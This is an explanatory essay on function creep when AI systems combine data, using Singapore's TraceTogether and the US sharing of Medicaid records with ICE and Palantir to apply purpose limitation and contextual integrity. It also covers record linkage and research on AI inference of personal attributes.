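# Function creep when AI systems combine data collected for different purposes

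## What function creep is, and the two ideas used to limit it

Function creep is the gradual, contestable expansion of a data system beyond the use its makers set it up for. For instance, an agency builds a register to pay pensions, and years later the police search it for suspects. The problem also arises when public bodies pool records they gathered separately for tax, welfare, immigration or policing, and use AI systems to analyse them. Two ideas guide most attempts to limit function creep. Purpose limitation is the rule that nobody may use data for a purpose incompatible with the one stated when it was collected. Contextual integrity is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting it came from.

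### Singapore's contact-tracing data

Singapore's government launched TraceTogether in March 2020 to find people who had been close to someone with COVID-19. A phone app, and later a small token, exchanged Bluetooth signals with nearby devices and stored an encrypted list of encounters for 25 days. The list was compiled without machine learning. If a user tested positive, health officials asked for the list and used it to trace contacts.

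On 8 June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, told reporters that the data was "only used for contact tracing", according to the South China Morning Post article *Singapore to give out coronavirus tracing devices called TraceTogether Tokens*. In a survey that November, 68% of respondents had quite high or very high confidence that the government would use the data for nothing else, according to *Singapore's Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust*, from the think tank CSIS.

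On 4 January 2021 Desmond Tan, a minister of state for home affairs, told Singapore's parliament that the police could obtain any data for criminal investigations, including TraceTogether data. The programme's website still carried the words "data will only be used for COVID-19 contact tracing", as Reuters noted in *Singapore COVID-19 contact-tracing data accessible to police* (2021). The next day Balakrishnan (2021), in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, explained that Section 20 of the Criminal Procedure Code lets police order anyone to produce data for a criminal investigation, and that nobody had exempted TraceTogether. "I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier," he told parliament. By then 78% of residents had joined the programme. The older statute had covered the data since the app went live, so the police could obtain it without anyone deciding to widen the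 programme's purpose.

Within the week, the government admitted the omission and promised a law in the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021). The Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021) allowed public agencies to use the data only for contact tracing, except that police could demand it for seven categories of serious offence, including terrorism, kidnapping, rape and drug crimes that carry the death penalty. These limits override every other written law. A person may refuse an order that breaches them, and an official who misuses the data faces a fine of up to 20,000 Singapore dollars, two years in prison, or both. Once the minister declares the system unnecessary, its administrator must delete the data. Besides the police exception, the bill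 allows processing to anonymise the data, which it does not count as use.

Before the bill passed, several members of parliament wanted to add lesser sexual offences and crimes against vulnerable people to the list. Tan (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, agreed that the data would help to solve such crimes but declined to add them because he considered them less serious than the seven categories. He also disclosed that police had asked for the data once, for a murder in May 2020, and had got nothing useful because the suspect's phone did not have the app. Australia already had stricter rules. The *Privacy Amendment (Public Health Contact Information) Act 2020* (Australian Parliament, 2020) made unpermitted use of data from the country's app a serious offence. The reporter Jamie Tarabay (2021), in *Countries vowed to restrict use of COVID-19 data*, described that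 law as barring any use beyond contact tracing.

Singapore kept to its limits. In April 2022 the home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, reported that police had not used the data in any investigation since the murder case (*Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data*, 2022). By 1 February 2024 the government had deleted all of it except the records from that case, which police will keep indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction or sentence (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry*, 2024). So the only contact-tracing data left is the data that police took for another purpose. Deletion also made the system harder to evaluate. When a member of parliament later asked how many cases it had found that ordinary tracing would have missed, the Ministry of Health answered that it no longer had detailed data.

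### Creep and innovation

The Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, pointed out that hundreds of publications a year used the term but none had analysed it. He defines function creep as a change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable". A system's proper activity is what people take it to be for, which provides the baseline for judging a change. A change is transformative if it makes the system a different kind of thing. Making a contact-tracing app faster doesn't do this, but using it to help solve murders does. The change is imperceptible when each step looks like a small extension of the last, which leaves people no obvious moment to object.

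Systems often acquire new uses, and most people call that innovation. In the preprint of the same article, Koops distinguished function creep from innovation by arguing that creep worries people both because of the change itself and because those responsible have not acknowledged it as a change that calls for discussion. On this view, a government that announces a new use, argues for it and puts it to a vote may be making a mistake, but the change is not function creep.

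The UN special rapporteur on privacy, Joseph Cannataci, cited TraceTogether as an example of "surveillance creep". Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs rejected that label in *Singapore's reply to the letter from Special Rapporteur* (2021). It said the amendments were not function creep either, because they cut back a police power that had previously covered all such data. The amendments did narrow the power the police had under the Criminal Procedure Code, but they also made permanent an exception that the minister had not mentioned to the public in June 2020. Under Koops's definition, the period before the law is a good example of function creep, because the police had the power and had tried to use it while the website promised the opposite. The law itself is a poor example because it was debated openly, though hurriedly.

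In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, the researcher Arif Kornweitz objects to the whole concept of function creep. He argues that algorithmic systems are built for reuse, so calling each reuse "creep" treats their normal operation as an accident and suggests that somebody had control in the first place. In one of his examples, an employer takes a system that regulates workers' access to company grounds and uses it to track attendance or check for face masks. His argument is a good reason for anyone who approves a data system to assume that others will find new uses for it. It is a weaker reason to give up the term, because Koops's remedy, as Kornweitz reports it, does not depend on creep being rare. Under that remedy, those in charge would regularly assess what a system now does and, where its function has shifted, either justify the shift or take steps to make it more acceptable.

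### When no single database changes

With TraceTogether, a new party gained access to a single set of records. Data fusion instead combines records from separate sources so that people can search or analyse them as one. In *Function creep en privacy*, a collection from the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, Prins, de Vries and colleagues (2011) define function creep to cover both cases. They say it occurs when someone adds new functions to a system meant for other purposes, or links systems or data intended for function A to others that have function B.

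Suppose a water company keeps meter readings for billing, a town keeps a register of residents to run its services, and a benefits agency keeps a file of people who claim as single adults. Somebody joins the three by address and gets a list of claimants who are registered as living alone but use enough water for three people. The suspicion that these claimants are hiding a partner is an inference, meaning a claim about a person that no source record states. It may be wrong, since a claimant might have a leaking pipe or run a home laundry.

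Koops's definition refers to a change in "a data-processing system's proper activity", but here it is hard to identify the system. The water company still sends bills, and the town and the benefits agency carry on as before. The new use belongs to the combined data, which had no purpose until someone combined it. A review of each database separately will therefore miss the new use, so whoever has to approve a fusion needs to assess the combined data as a new system with its own purpose. The US Supreme Court made the same point in 1989 in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee*. It held that a compiled summary of a person's criminal history can carry a privacy interest even when each entry is already a public record somewhere, because a summary is easier to find than scattered files.

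### Purpose limitation, from 1973 to the GDPR

The rule grew out of Americans' unease in the early 1970s about government computers and about the Social Security number, which made it easy to join one agency's records to another's. An advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare responded in 1973 with *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, which set out five principles of fair information practice. One was that people must have a way to stop an organisation from taking information it had obtained for one purpose and using it for another without their consent.

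The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), then a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a looser version in its 1980 privacy guidelines. Collectors had to specify their purposes by the time they collected the data. They could then use the data for those purposes, for others "not incompatible" with them, or for any purpose the person consented to or the law authorised. Section 20 of Singapore's code is an example of such legal authority, and it shows how broad the exception can be.

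Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set a stricter standard three years later. The government had planned a census for April 1983 under a statute that let municipalities use the answers to correct their registers of residents and let officials pass census data to other authorities. Citizens complained to the court, which suspended the census two weeks before it was due. On 15 December 1983 the court upheld most of the census but struck down those transfers. It held that the constitution protects a right to "informational self-determination", which means that individuals decide in principle when others may disclose and use their data. The state may restrict that right only through a statute that defines the purpose precisely and for the particular field. The restriction must also be proportionate, meaning that it is suited to its aim, needed for it and not excessive.

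The judges' reasoning applies directly to data fusion. They held that no piece of data is trivial under automatic processing, because its importance depends on what someone can link it to and use it for. They also worried that people who cannot tell what the authorities know about them may decide to stay away from a demonstration or a citizens' group. A similar worry arose in Singapore, where the lawyer Jonathan Kok told Tarabay that many people had written of switching their devices on only when they went out.

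The European Union adopted purpose limitation in its Data Protection Directive of 1995 and restated it in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Under Article 5, organisations must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process it further in a way that is incompatible with them. Kornweitz complains that it is often unclear what counts as incompatible, and that the broad mandates of police and intelligence agencies let them override the rule. The GDPR lists factors for comparing a new use with the original purpose, but this compatibility test only partly resolves the vagueness. The committee of 1973 left the choice about a new use to the person concerned, whereas under the GDPR that person's consent is one route among several, and the organisation that wants the new use usually makes the first judgment of whether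 it is compatible.

### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum set out her theory in a 2004 article and developed it in the book *Privacy in Context* (2010). Her starting point was that people routinely share sensitive information without feeling wronged, but resent it when information travels in a way the setting does not allow. An analyst describes a flow of information using five parameters: the subject, whom the information is about; the sender; the recipient; the information type; and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes, such as consent, confidentiality or legal compulsion.

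When a mother tells the school nurse that her son has asthma, the son is the subject, the mother the sender, the nurse the recipient, and a medical condition the information type. The transmission principle is confidentiality, on the understanding that the nurse will use the information to look after the boy. Hardly any parent would mind if the nurse warned the sports teacher before a cross-country run, but almost all would mind if she told an insurance salesman, though both are new recipients. A change in the transmission principle can matter as much as a change in recipient. If the law required the mother to report every illness in the family, the same conversation with the nurse would be a different flow.

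Applied to TraceTogether, the parameters show where the change lay.

| Parameter | The flow as promised | The flow to the police |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The user and the people nearby | The same |
| Sender | A user who has tested positive | Anyone involved in or assisting an investigation |
| Recipient | Health ministry contact tracers | Police |
| Information type | Up to 25 days of Bluetooth encounters | The same |
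| Transmission principle | Handed over on request, for contact tracing only | Legal compulsion |

The data is the same in both columns, so the government could truthfully insist that the app did not track anyone's location and still fail to address what upset people. The left-hand column is also less accurate for migrant workers. CSIS reported that they had been required to take part since May 2020, two months after the launch, so from then on they shared data under compulsion, even when it went only to contact tracers.

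### Where the two ideas part

Purpose limitation depends on what the collector declared when it gathered the data, while contextual integrity depends on what people in that setting may expect. The two often give the same answer, as they do for TraceTogether. They differ when the declaration is broad. If a town collects addresses "to improve public services", that wording can cover a fraud investigation, although no resident who signed up for a library card had that in mind. They also differ when the declaration is narrow. If a school promised to share medical details only with its own staff, it would break that promise by telling an ambulance crew about a pupil's asthma, even though everyone would expect the school to tell them.

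An auditor can check a declared purpose, provided its wording doesn't change. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Factsheet* (2020), Singapore's own statement of TraceTogether's purpose, is dated 8 June 2020, but a note on it shows that officials updated it on 6 January 2021, two days after the disclosure. Anyone responsible for holding a system to its purpose should therefore keep a dated copy of the statement.

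Expectations are harder to rewrite than a declared purpose, but also harder to establish. Balakrishnan defended police access partly by arguing that police can obtain phone and bank records, which are also sensitive. That is an argument about norms, and it has some force in a country used to such access. But Kornweitz asks who defines the norms that form the baseline. If expectations alone set the limit, an agency that intrudes often enough will eventually change what people expect. An assessor has good reason to use both ideas, because a fixed declaration guards against that drift and attention to the setting guards against a declaration so broad that it excludes nothing.

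For a long time, the effort of combining data did much to limit function creep. To join two agencies' files, people had to reconcile the formats, work out which records concerned the same person (a task known as record linkage), write a query and read the results. Few ideas justified that effort. AI makes each step less work. Models can match names that clerks spelled differently, extract facts from letters and case notes, and infer what no record states. An official can query the combined data in ordinary language, and an AI agent, meaning a model that retrieves data and takes actions with software tools over several steps, can search several databases for the answer. In Singapore, the secondary use (a use other than the one the data was collected for) required a formal police request, which failed because one phone lacked an app. In a fused database, an official can make the same change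 of purpose by typing a single question, without collecting new data or making a request that another agency could refuse.

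## Describing the data flows before judging them

In *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum turned her theory into a procedure for judging new uses of information, which she called a decision heuristic. An analyst describes who would pass what to whom, and on what terms, before deciding whether that is acceptable. The order matters because officials usually propose to combine records by naming a benefit, such as catching fraud. People then argue about the benefit before anyone has established which records would move. The heuristic has nine steps:

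1. Describe the new practice as a set of information flows.
2. Name the setting at a familiar level of generality, such as health care, and note any narrower setting inside it, such as a teaching hospital.
3. Identify the subjects, senders and recipients.
4. Identify the transmission principles.
5. Find the norms that already govern the setting and mark where the new practice departs from them.
6. Make a provisional judgment. Nissenbaum presumes in favour of established norms, so a departure counts against the practice until someone justifies it.
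7. Weigh the effects on people, including harm, lost freedom, unfairness and shifts in power.
8. Weigh the effects on what the setting is for, which in health care means above all treating the sick.
9. Recommend for or against the practice.

A dispute in the United States is a good test of these steps. Since June 2025, federal health officials have passed records from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants. ICE then passed some of the records to Palantir, a data analytics company that builds software for the agency.

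### From Medicaid to ICE and Palantir

People who enrol in Medicaid give their state's Medicaid office details such as their address, date of birth and immigration status, and their treatment later adds medical records to this data. States send data to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), part of the federal health department. CMS's two main databases cover more than 78 million people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*.

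CMS began giving patients' data to ICE in June 2025. The data reportedly covered people in California, Illinois, Washington state and Washington, D.C., according to *Attorney General Ellison sues Trump Administration for illegally sharing personal health data* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2025). Twenty states sued on 1 July, and two more joined later. On 9 July, CMS and ICE signed an agreement giving ICE direct access to both databases.

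On 12 August 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria blocked immigration enforcement from using the suing states' data. He found that ICE mainly wanted current addresses for people in the country unlawfully, but CMS appeared to have opened all its information about every patient, including citizens (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). After the agencies published their reasons in November, he relaxed the ban in a December order (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). CMS could now share citizenship, immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid ID, but only for noncitizens "not lawfully residing" in the country, and only if it could separate their data from other people's.

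Nine days later, on 7 January 2026, CMS sent ICE a file on millions of people, including people in the country legally. The states spent months trying to find out whose data had been shared, and the State of California's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) reproduces the answers. On 20 February government lawyers wrote that ICE had based its requests on its own records of removal cases. Shortly before the states filed their motion in late March, the lawyers said the data covered people listed as noncitizens in CMS's database, a different and much larger group that includes permanent residents and refugees. On 13 March they also gave an assurance that the data remained outside ICE's enforcement databases.

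The government agreed on 30 April to temporarily stop using the 22 states' data, as Adlin (2026) reported in *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight*. In late May, after officials admitted that CMS had sent more data than the order allowed, Chhabria paused the sharing.

NHPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports that court filings in July 2026 disclosed further copies of the data. CMS had accidentally sent ICE the January file again while sharing data from states outside the lawsuit. ICE deleted it, and a day later found that half a dozen users still had copies of the original. An ICE official told the court that nobody could promise the searches had found every version. On 16 July the states revealed that ICE had also given the data to Palantir. When the states asked how officials had made sure Palantir purged it, the officials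 answered that ICE had shared the data in a Microsoft Teams chat and that it was no longer there. Palantir said that it had purged the dataset on the government's instruction, and that its employees see customers' data only to help integrate and analyse it.

| Parameter | Enrolment in Medicaid | CMS to ICE, as the court allowed | CMS to ICE, 7 January 2026 | ICE to Palantir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
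| Subject | Anyone who enrols, mostly citizens | Noncitizens not lawfully residing in the US | Millions of people, including lawful residents | The people in the January file |
| Sender | The patient, then the state | CMS | CMS | ICE staff |
| Recipient | State Medicaid office, then CMS | ICE | ICE | Palantir staff |
| Information type | Identity, contact details, immigration status, medical records | Six items of identity, status and contact data | Medicaid enrolment data | The same data |
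| Transmission principle | Given to obtain health cover, for running health programmes only | Required by federal statute on request, for immigration enforcement | The same statute, but in breach of the court's limits | Contractor's access, to integrate and analyse ICE's data |

Palantir's statement in effect argues that the last column shows no real change of recipient, because the company works only on ICE's behalf. Many agencies use contractors this way. But ICE had no right to hold the January file, so no terms it set for Palantir could make the transfer proper. The last column also shows why an assessor should ask where copies are as well as which databases hold the data. The March assurance about enforcement databases did not cover files that staff had saved or sent through a chat.

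The litigation since then has mostly concerned the first row. In July the government asked Chhabria to let ICE receive data on a wider group, potentially all immigrants without some form of permanent status. He ruled on 3 September that ICE may not have the records of people with valid, unexpired visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He told the two sides to negotiate protection for people who are in the country lawfully but temporarily. These include immigrants who arrived as children and have permission to stay, and people from countries the government considers unsafe to return to. A full description of the subjects before the first transfer would have raised these questions a year earlier.

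### What ICE's software does with an address

ICE uses addresses in ELITE, an app made by Palantir. ELITE maps potential deportation targets, opens a dossier on each person and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address, according to 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*. The federal health department is one of several sources of the addresses. The score depends on where an address came from and how recent it is, according to 404 Media's account of the user guide, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. That account includes example scores of 98.95 and 77.25 out of 100. A fixed formula could produce such a score without machine learning, but ELITE does use generative AI to extract addresses from documents such as rap sheets and warrants, according to the *AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) published by ICE's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

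Nobody has shown that the January file reached ELITE, and the government's assurance in March suggests that the suing states' data had not reached it by then. Other Medicaid data may have reached it, because CMS had been sharing that data since June 2025 and the court's limits do not protect data from the other 28 states.

ICE also uses the map to find places where many people it might detain could live. Finding them involves an inference from many people's addresses, so an analyst should treat this use as a separate flow, with ELITE's database as the source, ICE officers as the recipients and everyone in the neighbourhood as a possible subject. A table that listed only the transfer of addresses would omit the use most likely to affect citizens who live nearby.

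### Which setting the records belong to

The choice of setting in step 2 can decide the outcome. ICE is an outsider if the setting is health care, but if the setting is the federal government, CMS and ICE are two offices of one organisation, so the records never left it.

Nissenbaum addressed a similar problem in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (2015). Companies and officials had begun to promise "respect for context", but "context" could mean a technical platform, an industry, a business model or a social domain such as education or health care. She argued that only respect for social domains protects people, because whoever runs a platform or a business can otherwise define its norms to suit themselves. By the same reasoning, if we describe the context as "government", we identify who owns the databases but learn little about what patients may expect. A woman who joins Medicaid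 before giving birth deals with a clinic and a benefits office, and she has no reason to think of either as part of the immigration service.

Nissenbaum's answer works less well where agencies already cooperate. State Medicaid offices check applicants' immigration status with DHS, so health cover and immigration control overlapped long before 2025. She accepts that settings overlap and sometimes conflict, but she offers no general rule for ranking them.

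An assessor can address this by repeating the analysis for each plausible setting. If the setting is health care, the transfer to ICE is a clear departure. If it is benefits administration, it is normal for DHS to confirm an applicant's status to a Medicaid office, but sending the applicant's address back so that officers can make an arrest is still a departure. The transfer looks ordinary only if all of government is one setting, and that definition is no use for the assessment because hardly any exchange between agencies could then count as a departure.

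### Finding the norms

The Medicaid norms were unusually easy to find because officials had written them down. ICE had a policy, dating from 2013 or earlier, against using the data for immigration enforcement, and the government had told patients so. CMS promised on its website to use personal information only to run its health programmes.

A 1952 statute, however, provides that information in any federal agency's records about the identity and location of noncitizens "shall be made available" to the immigration authorities on request. Congress passed it 13 years before it created Medicaid, so, as in Singapore, an older law had covered the data from the start. But in this case, ICE had publicly declined to use the data for at least 12 years.

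Nissenbaum allows that norms can come from law as well as custom, so her theory alone does not settle whether the statute or the policy was the established norm. The policy is the stronger candidate because it governed what the agencies did and what patients were told. Fox News quoted California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as saying that Californians had signed up on the understanding that their data would be used only to administer the programme. The official assurances make this plausible, but Bonta was a party to the lawsuit and was not citing a survey.

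Researchers can measure such understandings with a factorial vignette survey. They write a short description of an information flow with a blank for each parameter, fill the blanks with different values, and ask people to rate how acceptable each version is. Because the values vary independently, the researchers can estimate how much each one raises or lowers the ratings. A survey on Medicaid might describe an office that passes a patient's home address to ICE because a statute requires it, and then vary each element. Four kinds of patient, three recipients, six information types and five transmission principles would give 360 versions, and each respondent might rate a few dozen.

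Kirsten Martin and Nissenbaum used this method in *Measuring Privacy* (2016) to re-examine older polls, which had asked people how sensitive they found various types of information without saying who would get it. The recipient and use named in the vignettes had a large effect on the answers. In *Privacy Interests in Public Records* (2017), they asked about facts that anyone can in principle look up in government records, such as property ownership and criminal history. Respondents' judgments still depended on who supplied the facts and who received them.

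Noah Apthorpe and colleagues ran a much larger survey for *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (2018), in which 1,731 American adults rated how acceptable they found 3,840 flows of information from household devices, including some to the police. The owner's consent made flows more acceptable, while advertising and indefinite storage made them less so. In *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of Privacy Regulation* (2019), the team asked 195 parents to rate 1,056 flows from internet-connected toys and compared the ratings with the US law on children's online privacy. The law broadly matched what the parents found acceptable, though the ratings varied with the toy and the type of information. Researchers have since put similar scenarios to AI models.

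Before it shares records, a public body could make the same comparison by asking people to rate the flows that the law would allow. None of these four studies tested a transfer from a benefits agency to an enforcement agency, so they cannot show what Medicaid patients would accept. Singapore's survey on TraceTogether cannot show this either, because it measured trust in the government's promise and did not measure which uses people would have thought proper.

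An average survey rating near the middle of the scale can mean that everyone is indifferent, or that half the respondents approve strongly and half object strongly. A split is more likely for immigration enforcement, so researchers should report the spread of answers along with the average. They also have to decide whom to ask. Immigrants enrolled in Medicaid, all Medicaid patients and all voters would probably give different answers, and each group has some claim to be heard.

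In Nissenbaum's theory, popular approval does not make a data flow right, because the later steps allow an analyst to reject a widely accepted norm that harms a minority. But these steps often won't settle disagreements about a flow, because people who disagree about whether ICE should get an address will usually also disagree about how much a deportation counts as a harm.

### The presumption in favour of existing norms

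Even the narrow transfer that Chhabria allowed changes the recipient and the transmission principle, so the provisional judgment is against it. Critics object that such a presumption protects whatever norms people are used to, including bad ones. Ideas of family privacy once discouraged doctors from reporting suspected child abuse, and legislators were right to override those ideas.

Nissenbaum replies that the presumption in favor of established norms only puts the burden of proof on the new practice. Established norms deserve some deference because they have often adapted over time to a setting's purpose, but a new practice should replace them if it serves that purpose better. A doctor who reports child abuse passes that test, since protecting a child's health is part of a doctor's job.

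American administrative law places the burden similarly. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that agencies may change a policy but must explain why, and must explain more fully when people have relied on the old one. Judge Chhabria found no sign that the agencies had considered the damage to Medicaid, or whether ICE could manage with addresses alone. In December he called their new explanations "hardly masterpieces" but accepted them for the six items, because the law requires judges to be highly deferential. An agency can therefore win in court and still fail Nissenbaum's heuristic, because a court checks that the agency has given adequate reasons, while someone applying the heuristic has to decide whether those reasons are good enough.

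Nissenbaum's reply is weaker when an agency's own conduct gradually shifts the norm. After ten years of ICE using Medicaid addresses, the presumption would favour the practice, and anyone who wanted to stop it would bear the burden of proof. An assessor could still reject the practice using Nissenbaum's later steps. To keep the presumption from shifting, the assessor needs to choose a baseline date and justify it. For Medicaid the natural choice is May 2025, the month before the sharing began.

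### Weighing the effects

For people in the country unlawfully, the harm in step 7 is that an address they gave to get medical care can lead officers to their door. The government argued that their reliance on the old policy deserved "little to no weight" and that ICE's need for up-to-date contact details outweighed it. It added that the law typically requires noncitizens to give DHS such information anyway. In December, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that DHS was already entitled to these basic details, and found that neither the Privacy Act nor the health privacy rules barred the transfer.

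This argument is serious because ICE would gain only a more recent copy of facts it may lawfully demand. But contextual integrity concerns how information is passed on as well as what the information is. Even if a person broke the law by failing to report a new address to DHS, it does not follow that the hospital's billing record is a proper way to find it. The argument also does not cover citizens, whose records are of no use for immigration enforcement. Chhabria found it hard to imagine any legitimate need for patients' medical information.

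In step 8 the analyst considers Medicaid's own purpose. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, officials and health care providers from the suing states said that immigrants were leaving the programme and using less emergency and preventive care, and that hospitals were left with unpaid bills. Such statements, from one side of a lawsuit, are good evidence that people were afraid, but weaker evidence of how many left or how much of the fear came from data sharing rather than the wider immigration crackdown. Chhabria nonetheless found in both orders that the states were likely to suffer irreparable harm. The sharing could also make the data less accurate, because patients who expect ICE to receive their address have a reason to give an old one.

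In step 8, the analyst judges a flow by the purposes of the setting it came from, so ICE's aim of enforcing immigration law counts only in step 7, as one of the wider public interests. An ICE official could fairly object that this favours health care. Nissenbaum allows a practice to go ahead in rare circumstances despite the damage to the setting, but she does not say how strong the competing need must be.

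The January file fails on any reasonable weighing, because it exposed lawful residents' records without helping ICE find anyone it had a right to remove. The narrow transfer is harder to judge, because the heuristic weighs against it but the statute, as Chhabria read it, requires CMS to comply. An assessor who cannot refuse a transfer can still use the table to look for ways to reduce it. In March the government proposed that ICE filter the file it already held to find people with final removal orders, so ICE would keep many people's records in order to select a few. ICE could instead send CMS a list of the people with such orders, and CMS could return only their addresses. CMS would then learn who faces deportation, a new flow that needs its own column in the table, but this flow would concern only people whom ICE is already trying to remove.

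## Estimating what AI could learn from the combined data

A description of data flows lists the data each source provides, but not what the recipient could infer from the combined records, which is often more sensitive.

### Linking records without a shared identifier

When two agencies' files share no identifying number, someone has to decide whether the Maria Gonzales in one file is the M. Gonzalez in the other. The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter formalised a method for this in 1969, and it is still the most widely used, according to *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020).

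The method needs two probabilities for each field. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees when both records concern the same person. It is below 1 because clerks make typing errors and people change their names. The second, u, is the chance that the field agrees when the records concern different people. The ratio m/u measures how strongly an agreement favours a match. If the field disagrees, the ratio is (1 − m)/(1 − u) instead. Multiplying the ratios gives the result:

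odds of a match = prior odds × ratio for field 1 × ratio for field 2 × …

Suppose an agency compares a claimant's record with one drawn at random from a register of 10 million people that includes the claimant. The prior odds that both records belong to the same person are about 1 to 10 million. One person in 1,000 shares the claimant's surname, and one in 100 shares the first name. Birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, or 21,900 days.

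| Evidence | m | u | Ratio | Odds of a match so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 1 to 10,000,000 |
| Surname agrees | 0.95 | 0.001 | 950 | about 1 to 10,500 |
| Birth date agrees | 0.97 | 1/21,900 | about 21,200 | about 2 to 1 |
| First name agrees | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | about 190 to 1 |

When records are matched on surname and birth date alone, one match in three is wrong. If the first name also agrees, only about one in 190 is wrong. If the first name disagrees, the odds that the match is correct fall to about 1 to 10.

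Even when any one match is likely to be correct, errors add up over many lookups. If the agency looked up a million claimants this way, it would get about 4,600 full matches with strangers, and about 125,000 true matches would disagree on at least one field. Fellegi and Sunter therefore set two thresholds. The agency links pairs above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one and sends the rest to a clerk. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) explains that, for any chosen error rates, this rule sends as few pairs as possible to the clerk.

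The multiplication is valid only if the fields are independent, and first names and surnames often aren't, because both reflect a family's language. A common surname is also weaker evidence of a match. If one person in 50 has the surname, the final odds drop from 190 to 1 to about 10 to 1. Wrong links will therefore be more frequent in communities where many people share a few surnames, unless the agency estimates u separately for each name.

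Fellegi and Sunter's method compares fields that someone has already lined up, whereas large language models can match people from free text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum where many users write under pseudonyms. These people had linked to LinkedIn from their forum profiles, so the researchers could check the matches. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers before the test. A model summarised each account, a search program picked the 100 most similar summaries, Grok 4.1 Fast chose one, and GPT-5.2 checked the choice. When tuned so that 99% of its matches were right, the system found 45% of the people. An older statistical method, which compared attributes such as employers, cities and programming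 languages, found 0.1%.

The prior odds of a match matter here too. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's comments into an earlier and a later profile and tried to match the two. When only one profile in 10,000 had a counterpart, the system found about 9% of the counterparts, and 90% of the matches it made were correct. The LinkedIn result probably overstates the risk for more careful people, since the users in that test had not hidden who they were.

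An agency that joins named records seldom needs this technique. It matters when the combined data includes records from people who believed they were anonymous, such as complaints, tip-offs, survey answers or health data released for research.

### Inferring facts that no source holds

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, the comments of 520 Reddit users and had them infer eight attributes, such as age, income and place of birth. In one of their examples, a writer complains about being stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. GPT-4's answers matched the researchers' labels 85.5% of the time overall, with rates from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex, at about a hundredth of the cost of human labellers. When commercial anonymisation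 software deleted every place name it detected, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell only from 86% to 55%.

The researchers labelled only the attributes they could work out themselves, and their test covered about a quarter of the possible pairs of person and attribute. The 85% result therefore shows that GPT-4 inferred attributes from the available clues about as well as people did, not that it could learn 85% of anyone's attributes. GPT-4 is also far weaker than the models available in late 2026.

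Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with each person's age, gender and country to check guesses against. They removed messages in which people described themselves, then had Llama 3.3 guess those three details from the remaining messages. Anyone can download Llama 3.3, and it is well behind today's best models. They measured its performance by F1, which combines the share of guesses that are right (precision) with the share of cases found (recall) and equals 1 for a perfect result. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always giving the most common answer.

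For 212 of the Indian participants, the researchers also had Google and YouTube histories. YouTube searches predicted religion best (0.83), Google searches predicted income best (0.62), and ChatGPT conversations predicted education best (0.78). Anyone who held all three sources could use the best one for each attribute, and so learn more about a person than from any single source, even without combining clues across them.

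AI can also infer health information. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model inferred 2,166 demographic and mental health attributes from conversations, and its first guess was right for 76.5% of them. Accuracy varied widely by attribute and was only 39.6% for how often a person got social or emotional support.

### Sensitive facts from ordinary data

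The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, such as health, religion and sexual orientation. Article 9 forbids processing them unless an exception applies. This approach is easiest to apply when an official can tell whether a field is sensitive from its name.

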